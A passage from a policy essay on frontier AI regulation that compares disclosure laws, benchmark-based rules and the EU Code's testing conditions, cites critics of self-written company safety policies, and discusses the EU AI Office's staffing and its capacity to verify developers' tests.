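*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Disclosure laws can also hold companies to safety commitments they have already made. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which guided the drafting of SB 53, took a similar approach under the motto "trust but verify".

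Recent experience supports Bailey's point about speed. If a 2025 law had required OpenAI's two automated tests for High cyber ability, the company would have had to keep running them after they stopped distinguishing between models. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test that the law names. While the European Code was being drafted, some objected that frequent reports would take engineers away from safety work and that the Code's demands for outside access went well beyond normal practice.

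The case for stronger rules is that publishing a weak test doesn't improve it. Stelling and colleagues gave a median score of 18 per cent to policies that companies had been free to write themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the EU's most demanding duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

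Lawmakers can regulate the conditions of a test instead of naming a benchmark or leaving everything to the developer. The European Code mostly does this, with conditions such as access to a version with few safeguards, expert staff, enough time and outside evaluators. These conditions should stay useful longer than any set of questions, because testers will need time and access whatever the next model can do. This seems better than disclosure alone, but words such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" leave regulators with much the same difficulty that Stelling and colleagues found in company policies.

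Regulators therefore need enough specialists to recognise a poor test. In July the AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. It could then repeat some of their most important tests itself to check whether a reassuring result came from the model or from the way its developer had tested it.
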